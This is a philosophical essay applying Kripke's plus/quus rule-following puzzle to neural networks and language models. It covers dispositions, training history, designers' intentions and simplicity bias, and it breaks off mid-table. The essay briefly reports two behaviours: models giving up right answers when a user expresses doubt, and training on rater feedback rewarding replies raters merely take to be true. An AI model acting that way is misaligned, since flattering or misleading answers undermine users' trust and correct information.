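In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which is what she actually says and understands. Limited memory and lapses of attention affect performance. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people lose track of it. They know the rule for relative clauses but run out of memory while applying it.

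The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He argued that a machine, like a person, can fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure, and that a fair comparison should put similar constraints on machines and people. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) defend a related view of language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*. They criticise researchers who infer that a model lacks a competence when it failed because of something incidental, such as the wording of the task or a limit on output length. They also criticise dismissing a model's success because its method isn't a human one.

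In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested how much such incidental demands matter. To find out whether a model has learned some point of grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better, or skip the question and compare the probabilities it gives them. Hu and Frank found that models did worse on the more demanding kinds of test and that the difference was largest for small models. Similarly, language models generally do better on long sums and products when they can write out the steps than when they must answer at once.

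This is good advice on the evidential question, since one score under one prompt is poor evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't answer the constitutive question. A 28 may be a performance error in addition or a correct answer in carry-free addition. Researchers who call it a performance error have already decided that the model's competence is in addition.

The comparison with people also fails in an important way, because tiredness changes the speaker, while changing a prompt changes only the network's input. "19+19=" and "Add column by column: 19+19=" are two entries in the same input-output map, and the network is no more impaired when it receives one than the other. "Normal conditions" for a language model must therefore mean a particular set of inputs, rather than the absence of a fault in the model. There are several candidates: the bare question, the question with a request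 for working, the question after a few solved examples, or whatever wording most resembles the training texts. A model may compute a different function under each.

An engineer who chooses the prompt under which the model does best is already using addition as her standard for "best". Someone else could search for the prompt that produces the most quus answers, and with a capable model he would only have to include the definition of quus. The engineer would object that his prompt changes the question, while hers only helps the model answer it. That is surely right, but it relies on what the words in the two prompts mean, so it can't be part of an explanation of how "+" gets its meaning from dispositions.

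### Checking and voting

Someone who answers 28 to an addition problem may recheck her working and say, "No, 38. I forgot the carry." She seems to be judging her first answer by her own standard. Language models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves in a similar way, so a dispositionalist might propose that the correct answer is the one a system would settle on after checking.

This proposal has some merit. Suppose a model often changes 28 to 38 when it rechecks its working and hardly ever changes 38 to 28. Somebody who knew no arithmetic could record that pattern, so the dispositionalist can use it to tell slips from settled answers without mentioning addition. But models also sometimes give up a right answer because a user has expressed doubt, and the dispositionalist would have to explain why that revision isn't a correction. He would also have to accept that any answer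 which survives every check is correct by definition, including the 28 that the pupil who never carries gets each time she checks 19 + 19 by the same method. The proposal can't be applied to Network C, which has no means of checking its answers.

Engineers often use voting instead. They run a language model many times on one question, choosing each token at random according to its probability, and take the most common final answer. If each run has a 60% chance of giving 38 and a 40% chance of giving 28, 38 wins a vote of 101 runs about 98% of the time. If the percentages are swapped, 28 wins just as often. Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer is already more probable. This improves accuracy when a model's right answers coincide and its wrong ones differ from one another. Engineers know that it often does so because they have compared the winning answers with an answer key.

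The same example raises a problem for Warren's notion of stability, because whether the model has the kind of disposition that Warren requires depends on a setting outside its weights. When the model chooses tokens at random, about 40% of the answers will be 28 however many times the engineers run it, so 38 is not a stable answer. With greedy decoding, the same weights give 38 every time if the model answers immediately and "3" is the most probable first digit, so the answer is stable.

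### What will happen and what should

Kripke has another objection to dispositionalism, which he considers more basic. He demands that a reply to the skeptic show why 125 is the justified answer, but a disposition settles only what a speaker will say, not what she should say. He writes that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive".

Guardo sets out the usual version of this argument. If "+" means plus, a speaker ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, regardless of what she wants. (This obligation can be outweighed, for instance if somebody threatens to hurt her for giving the right answer.) Having a disposition puts her under no such obligation, so meaning can't consist in dispositions.

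Many philosophers deny that meaning imposes obligations, including Hattiangadi and, in joint work, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. Berg reports that Hattiangadi distinguishes what is truly normative, in that it prescribes something, from what is merely relative to a norm. For example, a parcel can exceed the weight limit for the cheapest postage without violating any obligation. Similarly, 5 can be the wrong answer to 68 + 57 even if the speaker had no duty to say 125. She may say 5 as a joke, which works only because the answer is wrong. If she ought to give the right answer, the reason may be something other than meaning, such as her wish to pay what she owes.

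This reply is especially plausible for machines, since hardly anyone would say that network C has a duty to carry the 1. If it is correct, the normativity objection fails as a separate argument against dispositionalism. The error objection still stands, because it depends only on a difference between correct and incorrect answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss among the many philosophers who accept that difference, and Berg bases his case against Warren on that difference alone, without appealing to any "ought".

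Reiland reaches a similar result by a different argument. He thinks Kripke's demand for guidance applies to speakers, who use words on purpose, but not to the mental representations that make purposes possible. But he thinks the finitude and error problems also arise for those representations. A dispositionalist about networks can therefore set aside guidance and duty, but still has to explain why 28 is wrong.

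A dispositionalist could refuse to explain what makes an output a mistake. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the skeptic's conclusion that no criteria of correctness govern the use of words, but denies that this makes communication impossible. It proposes treating meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for a speaker on her own, as the stability of her dispositions. On this view, the pupil who says 28 is mistaken only in the sense that she disagrees with her class. Network C agrees with every exact copy of itself and disagrees with ordinary calculators on 100 sums. An engineer who deleted its extra ReLU term would make it agree with the calculators, but she could not claim to have repaired it.

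## Can training, designers or users supply the standard of correctness?

A weak heart is malfunctioning, even though no engineer decided what hearts should do. Many philosophers explain this by saying that hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, and that this history makes pumping blood the heart's purpose. If training can give a network a purpose in the same way, it might supply the standard of correctness that dispositionalism lacks. An output would then be a mistake if it departed from what training selected the network to do, however reliably the network produced it.

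### Hoverflies and quoverflies

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a general theory of such purposes in the 1980s and applied it to Kripke's puzzle in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). She agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't supply a standard, and that a rule the speaker states to herself needs interpreting. But she argues that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose, and that some purposes are never stated, even silently. These unstated purposes are biological. A mechanism's biological purpose is what it did in the past that explains why animals still have it. Such a purpose isn't a sign, so it needs no interpretation and the regress of interpretations doesn't start.

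Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which turns to intercept passing females rather than flying straight at them. The turn equals the angle of the female's image on his retina minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees. According to Millikan, following this rule is one of his purposes because his ancestors caught females by conforming to it, even though he presumably doesn't consult a formula.

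Suppose that no female happened to produce an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in a certain direction. Every successful chase then also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which requires the same turns outside that range and no response within it. She replies that no ancestor caught a female because he followed the quoverfly rule. The exception contributed nothing to any chase, so the explanation can leave it out, just as an explanation of why a red, fur-lined coat is warm can mention the fur and leave out the color. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to arithmetic. Our predecessors' survival wasn't due to following the quus rule, so following it isn't one of our biological purposes.

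Millikan also answers the error objection. If every healthy male had a blind spot at those speeds and did nothing, the quoverfly rule would match the males' dispositions exactly, but they would still fall short of the hoverfly rule, because doing nothing never helped an ancestor reproduce. A purpose can even go unfulfilled nearly every time. For example, sperm tails are for reaching an egg, but very few sperm reach one.

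Nobody inherits a rule for the plus sign, so Millikan needs purposes that an animal can learn. A rat that falls ill soon after eating something later avoids that taste. If it falls ill after eating soap, avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan argues that what a person means by "plus" similarly comes from applying general human ways of learning to that person's arithmetic lessons. She leaves it to psychologists to identify those ways of learning. When people ask how she knows that we don't all mean quus, she answers that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the words "we all mean plus". That is true, but it shows only that the sentence can't be false, and doesn't explain what makes plus the function we mean.

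### From evolution to training

A network's training is more like the rat's learning than the hoverfly's evolution, since no population of networks has to reproduce. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that on some leading theories, learning is enough to give an internal state a function. They ask whether a language model's internal states and words can be about things in the world by themselves, or only because people interpret them that way. They argue that to be about things by themselves, the states must carry information about those things and have a history that gives them a function involving those things.

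The appeal to history is meant to explain how a system can make errors. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Because the frog's evolutionary history gave it the function of catching flies, we can say that it mistook the dirt for a fly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. A model learns about the world through text people wrote, much as most people know about enriched uranium only from others. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions that prediction may serve, such as making true statements. They don't claim that models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that what matters is a direct connection between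 a representation and things in the world.

Addition is a slightly awkward case for this approach because nobody physically interacts with numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that logical words such as "and" may get their meaning entirely from their relations to other words. Relations don't seem to be enough for "+", since the complete pattern of relations in the four-token network fits both addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 5. If they aren't enough, the history has to determine which function "+" means.

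### Trained on sums below 57

Of the two engineers, one wanted an adder and the other a quadder, but both used the same training examples and got the same network. The network's history of selection therefore fits plus and quus equally well, just as the speaker's past sums did.

Jerry Fodor raised a related objection to selection accounts of meaning. In a frog's usual surroundings, nearly all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at small dark things therefore eats as well as one that snaps at flies, and its history doesn't settle which its brain is detecting. Fodor's two descriptions coincide throughout the frog's environment, whereas the engineers can distinguish plus from quus by adding a larger sum to the training examples. But the skeptic would then only have to raise the threshold at which the two functions differ.

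The selectionist can reply, as Millikan did, that selection favours whatever explains success. In Network B, the hand-built quadder, the units that detect a 57 all output zero for numbers up to 56. Deleting them would leave every output on the training examples unchanged, so they don't help explain the low loss, just as the coat's red colour doesn't help explain its warmth. If such a network came out of training on these sums, its purpose would be to add, and its answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would be a mistake, like the fly's failure to turn in his blind spot.

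This is a good argument against quus, but it also counts against plus. The network kept its loss low by giving the sum when both numbers were below 57. What addition and quus require for larger numbers made no difference to the loss. If we drop those requirements, the remaining rule covers only numbers below 57, and by that rule neither 125 nor 5 is a mistake.

The selectionist might say that "below 57" is itself a needless restriction on a general rule. Millikan relies on a judgement of this kind. She admits to assuming that the quoverfly rule really is the hoverfly rule with a complication added, and that this depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. She doesn't defend the distinction, since she takes that to be a different task from answering Kripke. But for the engineers' network, this distinction has to do most of the work. (Whether greater simplicity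 can favour plus is a separate question.)

The male hoverfly turns to catch a female, and geometry determines which turn would intercept her at 505 degrees per second. His purpose therefore gives a reason to extend the rule to speeds that never occurred. The skeptic could try to reinterpret that purpose too, but he would have to explain why catching a female at that speed wouldn't count. The network's training only compares outputs with the answers on a list, so it provides no further purpose from which anyone could work out the right answer to a sum that isn't there.

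One could look instead at where the list came from. Suppose the first engineer produced her answers with an adding program and the second produced his with a quadding program. A selectionist could then say that the networks have different purposes, despite their identical weights, because they learned to match different sources. On any historical account, two physically identical things can have different functions, so this isn't absurd. But the selectionist must then explain what makes one program an adding program and the other a quadding program. The natural answer is that their programmers meant them to be, which relies on the people behind the training rather than on the training itself.

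### Trained on other people's mistakes

A language model learns from text that contains wrong sums. Suppose that "19+19=" appears 1,000 times in this text, followed by 38 in 900 cases and by 28 in the other 100, where somebody forgot to carry. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token. A model that gives 38 a probability of 99% and 28 a probability of 1% has an average loss of about 0.47 on these examples. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has a loss of about 0.33, the lowest possible if it can't tell the cases apart. Training therefore favours the model that makes the mistake more probable.

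The problem is even worse when the context distinguishes the cases. On the worksheet of a pupil who has already written "18+15=23" and "27+36=53", the best prediction after "19+19=" is 28. A model that gives 38 a high probability there is wrong by the standard of prediction.

The selectionist can answer this too, since people and calculators mostly add correctly and so most of the sums in the text are right. If a model contains a mechanism that adds, that mechanism helps to explain the model's success on most of them. Adding could therefore be the mechanism's function even if the function of the whole model is prediction, just as a heart's function is to pump blood although the animal does much else. The proposal is reasonable, but it depends on finding such a mechanism, and it doesn't exclude a second one whose function is to reproduce pupils' forgotten carries. The output of 28 could then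 count as a failure of the adding mechanism but a success of the second.

A male hoverfly will chase a pebble or a distant bird, but only catching females ever produced offspring, so only that is part of his purpose. By contrast, when a network is trained to predict text, matching a mistake in the text lowers the loss just as matching a correct sum does, so the mistakes also helped to select the weights.

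Grindrod has a different reason for doubting that prediction could give a model functions involving the world. Suppose engineers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words didn't refer to anything. The model could still become very good at predicting the next word. Success at prediction therefore doesn't show that a model's function is to describe anything.

### Trained in several stages

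After training a language model to predict text, companies usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often replies that people have written or approved. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same prompt. Engineers train a second model to predict those rankings, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. For mathematics, engineers can instead score answers with a program that compares each final answer with an answer key.

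Each stage suggests its own standard for the worksheet of the pupil who never carries:

| Stage | What training favours | Favoured answer to 19 + 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The next token in the text | 28 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | The reply in the example | Whatever its author wrote |
| Human feedback | The reply that raters would prefer | 38, if they want the sum and check it |
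| Automatic checking | The answer in the key | 38, if the key lists sums |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback plays a special role because it gives the model the function of making true statements. Companies usually tell raters to prefer truthful replies, so a reply's score depends partly on facts about the world. The model can have this function even if it is often inaccurate, just as an animal may often flee when there is no predator without losing the function of detecting predators.

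But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If a rater misses a forgotten carry, 28 earns the same score as a correct answer would, so the history fits "say what is true" and "say what raters will take to be true" equally well where the raters are right, and fits the second better where they are wrong. A selectionist could answer that approval is only a means to truth, as the moving image on his retina is the hoverfly's means to a female. That would work if false but convincing replies had no effect on the weights, but they do. What makes truth the aim is that the company wanted true answers and used raters to get them. (Whether a model in fact learns the goal its makers intended is another matter.)

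Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states have meaning. It is usually a small part of training, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, surpassed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. This is a good reason to doubt that a model's abilities depend on fine-tuning, but a weaker reason to doubt that its states get their purpose that way. A factory may spend weeks making steel strips and a second stamping a scale on each, but the scale is what makes a strip a ruler. A later stage can also give an old mechanism a new function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly, and a wing feather is now for flying. But the later stage has to act on the mechanism in question, so if the raters never saw a sum, their feedback can't have given the model's arithmetic a new purpose.

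A prompt can add another standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may acquire a temporary function from examples in its prompt, even though its weights stay the same. For example, someone might give it "18+15=23" and "27+36=53" and ask for 19 + 19. The examples fit addition without carrying, which seems to make 28 the right answer and 38 a mistake. But the examples, like training data, fit more than one rule. They also fit "add the numbers and subtract 10", which gives 58 for 23 + 45, where carry-free addition gives 68.

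A selectionist doesn't have to choose one stage of training, because a model might have several functions, as hearts and hands do. But then an output can't be judged simply correct or incorrect until someone specifies which function matters on that occasion, and the training record doesn't determine which one does.

### Designers and users

Engineers routinely settle such questions by deciding what a system is for. If the first engineer specifies that her network must return the sum of any two whole numbers up to 100, an output of 5 for 68 + 57 is a bug, even if the training examples didn't settle the answer. The specification can cover sums that were never in training, and engineers can use it to identify mistakes in the training examples.

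Users can also set a standard that the designers never considered. A teacher who wants to show her class what happens when people forget to carry might use network C because it gives 28 for 19 + 19. If an engineer removed its extra ReLU term, she would complain that he had broken it. Her purpose is the standard for whether the output suits her lesson, but a customer who paid for an adder can still call network C faulty because it doesn't meet the specification the engineer promised. Buechner asked which users have the authority to stipulate a computer's function, but often nobody needs a single authority, because people are asking about different purposes.

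The standard may also come from the language the system uses. Grindrod thinks that theories of how words get their meaning suit language models better than theories of how mental states get theirs. A person can use a word meaningfully because it already belongs to a language, and Grindrod argues that a model's output can be meaningful for the same reason. On such a view, a model that writes "19+19=28" has written something false, whatever its purpose and whether or not it has any inner grasp of addition, because "+" already stands for addition in the notation it is using.

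Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post about their paper that language models are increasingly part of systems that use tools. If such a system passes 68 + 57 to a calculator, the calculator's specification determines what the calculator should return, and the language model should pass on the right numbers and report the result. People still set the standard, though different people may have set different parts of it.

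For practical purposes this answer is satisfactory. Unlike the calculator that fell from the sky, the network has designers who can set its standard. But the engineer can set it only if she means addition by "sum", which is what the skeptic disputes. If Millikan's theory works for people, it could support the engineer's meaning and, through it, the network's standard. This is more promising than applying the theory directly to the training examples, because human learning has long served purposes outside any list of sums. But Millikan would still need the account of human learning that she left to psychologists.

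### Kripke's skeptical solution

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that no fact about a speaker constitutes her meaning plus, and asks instead when people may say that she means it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a community may say so if they find, in enough cases, that her use of the word agrees with theirs. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke adds that her wrong answers should mostly look like slips in the procedure the others use, and should not often be as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57. Talk of meaning is useful because it helps people deal with one another, as when a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

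On this view, an engineer may call 28 the wrong answer to 19 + 19 because people who do sums would correct it. Calling an output wrong doesn't report a fact hidden in the network's weights. She may also say that network C adds but has a bug, since its answers match theirs on 99% of its sums and its errors look like forgotten carries. She would have less reason to say that network B adds badly, because it gives the answer Kripke calls bizarre on every larger pair up to 100. If the skeptic asks what ultimately makes 38 correct, she can only point to the practice of checking and correcting sums.

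According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kripke and Millikan both look outside the speaker for the reason that she means plus, but they disagree about what that reason is. Millikan denies that being wrong is the same as disagreeing with other people. In jackstraws, a player tries to pick up one straw from a heap without moving the rest. If another straw moves, she has failed, even if everyone else plays just as badly. Similarly, a false statement fails even when the whole community accepts it.

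Appealing to agreement also has a problem. As Blackburn pointed out, communities are finite too, so their practice leaves the same rivals open. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a general version of this objection, which it traces to Boghossian. Even if "she means addition" doesn't state a fact, there must be conditions under which it is correct to say, and something must fix those conditions rather than deviant ones. If nothing can rule out the deviant alternatives for "+", it is hard to see how anything could rule them out for "agrees with us".

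### If no other kind of fact will do

An engineer can describe weights, dispositions and training records completely without mentioning what anything means. Non-reductionists think this is why such facts can't explain meaning. They hold that when a speaker means addition by "plus", this is a fact in its own right, and nobody should expect to explain it in terms of other kinds of facts.

They reach this view by different routes. Boghossian relies on the finitude objection. If a speaker means plus, but her dispositions and other non-semantic features don't settle whether she means plus or quus, then her meaning plus must be something beyond those features. He defends this conclusion for the contents of thoughts but finds it implausible for the meanings of words taken by themselves. John McDowell thinks the puzzle arises from the mistaken assumption that whatever is in a speaker's mind needs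 interpreting before it can require one answer rather than another. Without that assumption, there is no regress of interpretations to stop. Barry Stroud argues that the skeptic asks for facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, together with rules for what to say about them. He thinks these are impossible to provide, so failing to provide them doesn't show that anything is wrong with meaning.

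Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a primitive state and called it desperate, since it leaves the nature of the state a mystery. He also couldn't see how a finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn replied that the skeptic never argues for his assumption that meaning must reduce to something else. That reply is fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who accepts Stroud's diagnosis and stops looking for an inner instruction can still ask what makes it possible for a word to have correct and incorrect uses.

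If the non-reductionists are right, an engineer can't derive that 28 is a mistake from the weights, the chip's specification and a log of every training step, or from any more records of the same kind. It may still be a mistake, because she can say that she built the network to add, and a non-reductionist will accept her intention as part of the explanation without asking her to reduce it to facts about her brain. McDowell's view also suggests why a network's training isn't enough by itself. On Alexander Miller's account of that view, people learn to follow rules by being brought into a custom, and the training this involves can't be described without mentioning meaning, whereas a log of weight changes can be described without it.

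Non-reductionism has less clear implications for a network that supposedly means plus independently of anyone's intentions. Boghossian argues that determinate meanings don't supervene on non-semantic facts, which would allow two speakers to differ in what they mean while being alike in every other respect. Two copies of one network file, with the same training and users, could then follow different rules, which few engineers would believe. Other non-reductionists avoid this result. They hold that nobody can explain meaning in other terms, but they can accept that any difference in meaning comes with some other difference. On their view, a network's weights, history and use might together settle which rule it follows, even though no one could deduce the rule from them.

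## Is quus ruled out because plus is simpler?

Most people who first meet quus object that it is needlessly complicated. Its definition contains a threshold and an exception that seem to have no point, and scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. This objection can support two claims. The first is that children and networks end up with plus because something in the way they learn favours simple functions. The second is that when someone's behaviour fits both functions, the greater simplicity of plus makes it true that she follows plus. Experiments can test the first claim. But even if it is true, the second may be false, because simplicity could explain how someone came to follow plus without being what makes plus the rule she follows.

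### Kripke's objection and Lewis's reply

Kripke argued that simplicity doesn't rule out quus, because it can help people choose between hypotheses only when it is already clear what each one claims, as when a doctor attributes a patient's symptoms to one disease rather than two. The skeptic denies that any fact about the speaker makes "she means plus" true rather than "she means quus", and preferring the simpler hypothesis can't create such a fact.

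This is a good objection to using simplicity as evidence for what someone means, but an engineer can still use simplicity to predict a network's outputs. Before running the network on 68 + 57, she may guess 125 because plus is simpler, and the weights determine whether she is right. Once she knows the whole input-output map, she has no outputs left to predict.

The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a different role in 1983. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he defends what he calls the naive solution. On this solution, adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is not. The speaker has no intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. Lewis thinks this is correct, provided that some properties really are more natural than others. Having unit charge, for example, is highly natural, and being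 grue is much less so. Addition isn't perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two cases with an "or".

On Lewis's view, a word refers to the most natural thing that fits how people use it and are disposed to use it. Naturalness works like age in an election where ties go to the older candidate. Her age is part of what makes her the winner, though it isn't evidence that she received more votes. Kripke's objection therefore doesn't apply to Lewis, who isn't using naturalness as evidence for some further fact. Lewis can also explain how people mean quus when they discuss Kripke. They would answer 5 if asked for 68 quus 57, so there is no tie between plus and quus for naturalness to break.

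Lewis can answer the finitude objection directly. If a speaker's dispositions fit both addition and a version of quus that differs only for inaccessible numbers, the speaker means addition because it is more natural. The error objection is harder for him. Network C, which forgets to carry when both numbers end in 9, matches addition on only 99% of its inputs and matches a less natural function on all of them. To call its other outputs mistakes, Lewis would have to let naturalness outweigh some lack of fit, and say how much. For the pupil who never carries, naturalness may even favour the wrong function. If we judge by operations on columns of digits, carry-free addition is simpler than addition, since each column is independent of the others.

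### Natural functions and self-knowledge

The Encyclopedia reports several objections to Lewis, including Boghossian's doubt that naturalness applies to functions at all. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and such properties appear in the laws of nature. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both these properties and functions on numbers. A defender of Lewis could reply that addition does appear in laws, since the electric charge of an object is the sum of the charges of its parts. But most functions people have in mind, such as the one that pairs each month with its number of days, don't appear in physical laws, so this reply would leave them unranked for naturalness.

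Kripke and Crispin Wright object that appeals to simplicity make it mysterious how people know what they mean. A speaker who answers 125 knows that this fits what she meant by "+" without looking for the simplest hypothesis that explains her past answers. People also normally take her word for what she means. It is hard to see why they should if her meaning depends partly on naturalness, an objective matter on which she is no expert.

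This objection is weaker than it looks, because people often know something without knowing what makes it true. For example, they recognised water long before anyone knew it was H2O. Lewis still has to explain why speakers are usually right about what they mean, but he needn't claim that they reason about naturalness. The objection hardly affects networks, since an engineer can work out which function a network computes without any report from the network. Boghossian's doubt is more serious for networks, because the engineer needs some way to tell which of two functions is more natural.

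### Which definition is shorter?

One way to compare the simplicity of plus and quus is by the length of the shortest program that computes each. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis as the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because any program that prints it must be about as long as the record. No general method finds the shortest program, so researchers estimate complexity, for example by measuring how much a file shrinks when they compress it.

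In the programming language Python, "x+y" defines addition in 3 characters. A straightforward definition of quus, "x+y if x<57 and y<57 else 5", takes 27. But suppose a language called Q is the same as Python except that "+" stands for quus. In Q, "x+y" defines quus in 3 characters, while addition takes 4, as "x--y", which subtracts minus y from x.

The invariance theorem limits how much such choices can matter. Let K_P(f) be the length of the shortest program for a function f in language P, and K_Q(f) the length of the shortest one in Q. If both languages are general enough to express any program, there is a constant c such that, for every f:

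K_P(f) ≤ K_Q(f) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in P that runs programs written in Q. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest Q program for f gives a P program for f. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every f. Exchanging P and Q gives a limit in the other direction.

For very long descriptions, the constant c hardly matters. A billion random digits, for example, are complex in both Python and Q. But the definitions of plus and quus differ in length by only a couple of dozen characters, and c can easily be larger than that, so the theorem allows plus to be simpler in one language and quus to be simpler in the other.

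In any language, only finitely many programs are as short as the shortest program for plus, so by description length plus is simpler than all but finitely many of its infinitely many rivals. But the skeptic needs only one rival, and once he has chosen it, he can choose a language in which it is simpler than plus. If the engineer insists on Python because its "+" stands for addition, she assumes that something already makes "+" stand for addition. If she insists on the most natural language, she needs Lewis's distinction again.

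### Do networks favour simple functions?

A network's architecture favours some functions over others, whatever language we use to describe them. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, training that searches among settings is more likely to find a simple function. The paper predicts this bias in many types of network.

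Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested the effect of this bias on small networks. Each input was a string of seven 0s and 1s, and each output was a single 0 or 1. There are 128 such inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions on them. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit all 64 training examples, and all but one of these are quus-like rivals of the intended function. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better on the test than a coin toss.

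The researchers gave an untrained network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a fixed order and applying a measure based on compression. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. A function's probability fell by roughly half for each extra bit of complexity, but the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so the total probability was about the same at each level of complexity.

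The researchers weakened this bias by drawing the random weights from a wider range. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that the network was now much more likely to compute one of them. The researchers then trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starting points until the networks fitted all 64 examples. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the test inputs when the intended function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

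This is better evidence than earlier studies provided, because they could rarely change the strength of the bias and so couldn't exclude other explanations. Mingard and colleagues also found that, among the functions that fitted the examples, training was generally most likely to find those that random weights produced most often. This effect resembles Lewis's tie-break, but it is a cause of what the network learns, not a standard for what it ought to output.

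The bias can also work against an engineer who wants a quadder. With a standard deviation of 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the intended one. Averaged over every possible intended function, networks with either strength of bias do no better than a learner that picks at random, so a preference for simplicity helps only if people mostly want simple functions.

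Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify images. When they weakened the bias, the networks made more errors on both handwritten digits and small photographs, although these networks were too large for them to repeat all their calculations. They suggest that recent language models also depend on biases that come from the training method. The claim that simplicity helps explain what networks learn is therefore well supported for small networks and plausible for large ones, though simplicity is probably only part of the explanation for large networks.

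### What a guarantee of good generalisation covers

Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks. A learner can prefer simple functions without excluding complex ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial:

w0 + w1·x + w2·x² + w3·x³ + …

Training minimises the misfit with the data plus a penalty of γ^j·wj² for each coefficient wj, where γ is greater than 1, so the penalty grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty uses only w0 and w1. If they don't, the polynomial can still use higher powers. Wilson compared an order-15 polynomial with this penalty to an order-15 polynomial without it and to an order-2 polynomial. On three problems, the penalised polynomial did as well as the other two or better, whatever the amount of data.

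He also gives a mathematical guarantee that applies to large networks. Suppose an engineer draws n examples at random from some source and finds a function that fits them all. Let K be the length in bits of the function's shortest description. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is no more than:

√((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 2,600 examples, there is a 95% probability that the error rate is at most about 12% for a function with a 100-bit description, or about 16.5% for one with a 200-bit description. If plus has a shorter description than quus, its guaranteed maximum error rate is lower.

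But the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so it doesn't apply to 68 + 57 if the source contains only sums of numbers below 57. It also doesn't favour Python over Q because, as Wilson points out, it holds for any prior (any initial weighting of the functions). An engineer who decided in advance to measure descriptions in Q would get an equally valid guarantee, with a lower figure for quus than for plus.

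### How small weights turn a quadder into an adder

Engineers often build a preference for simplicity into training with weight decay, a penalty for large weights. A common version adds to the loss a small constant times the sum of the squared multipliers. For network A, which outputs x + y, this sum is 1² + 1², or 2. Network B, the hand-built quadder, has a multiplier of 200, which alone contributes 40,000 to its sum.

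A better design could compute quus with smaller multipliers, but not with ones as small as an adder needs. When y is 56 and x goes from 56 to 57, quus drops from 112 to 5. The network must turn a change of 1 into a change of 107, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the multipliers have to enlarge it. If three layers enlarge the difference by the same factor, each multiplies it by about 4.75, and the squared multipliers add up to at least 3 × 4.75², or about 68. A three-layer network can add with a total below 4. Using more layers can reduce the minimum total for quus, but never below 25, and addition needs a smaller total whatever the number of layers.

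Further training on numbers below 57 would change network B only because of the penalty. The units that detect a 57 play no part in those sums, so shrinking their weights reduces the penalty without affecting the fit. Training gradually removes the part of the network that turns 125 into 5. Network B ends up giving very nearly 125 for 68 and 57, even though no training example contained a number above 56.

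### The same weights with a different encoding

This result depends on how the engineer encodes numbers. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs ReLU(a + b). If a and b are x and y, this is network A with a ReLU at the end, which makes no difference because the sum is never negative. Now suppose the program supplying the inputs negates numbers from 57 to 100 and leaves smaller numbers unchanged. Each number still has its own code, and the training examples below 57 are the same.

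| Sum | Ordinary codes | Output | Codes with minus signs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
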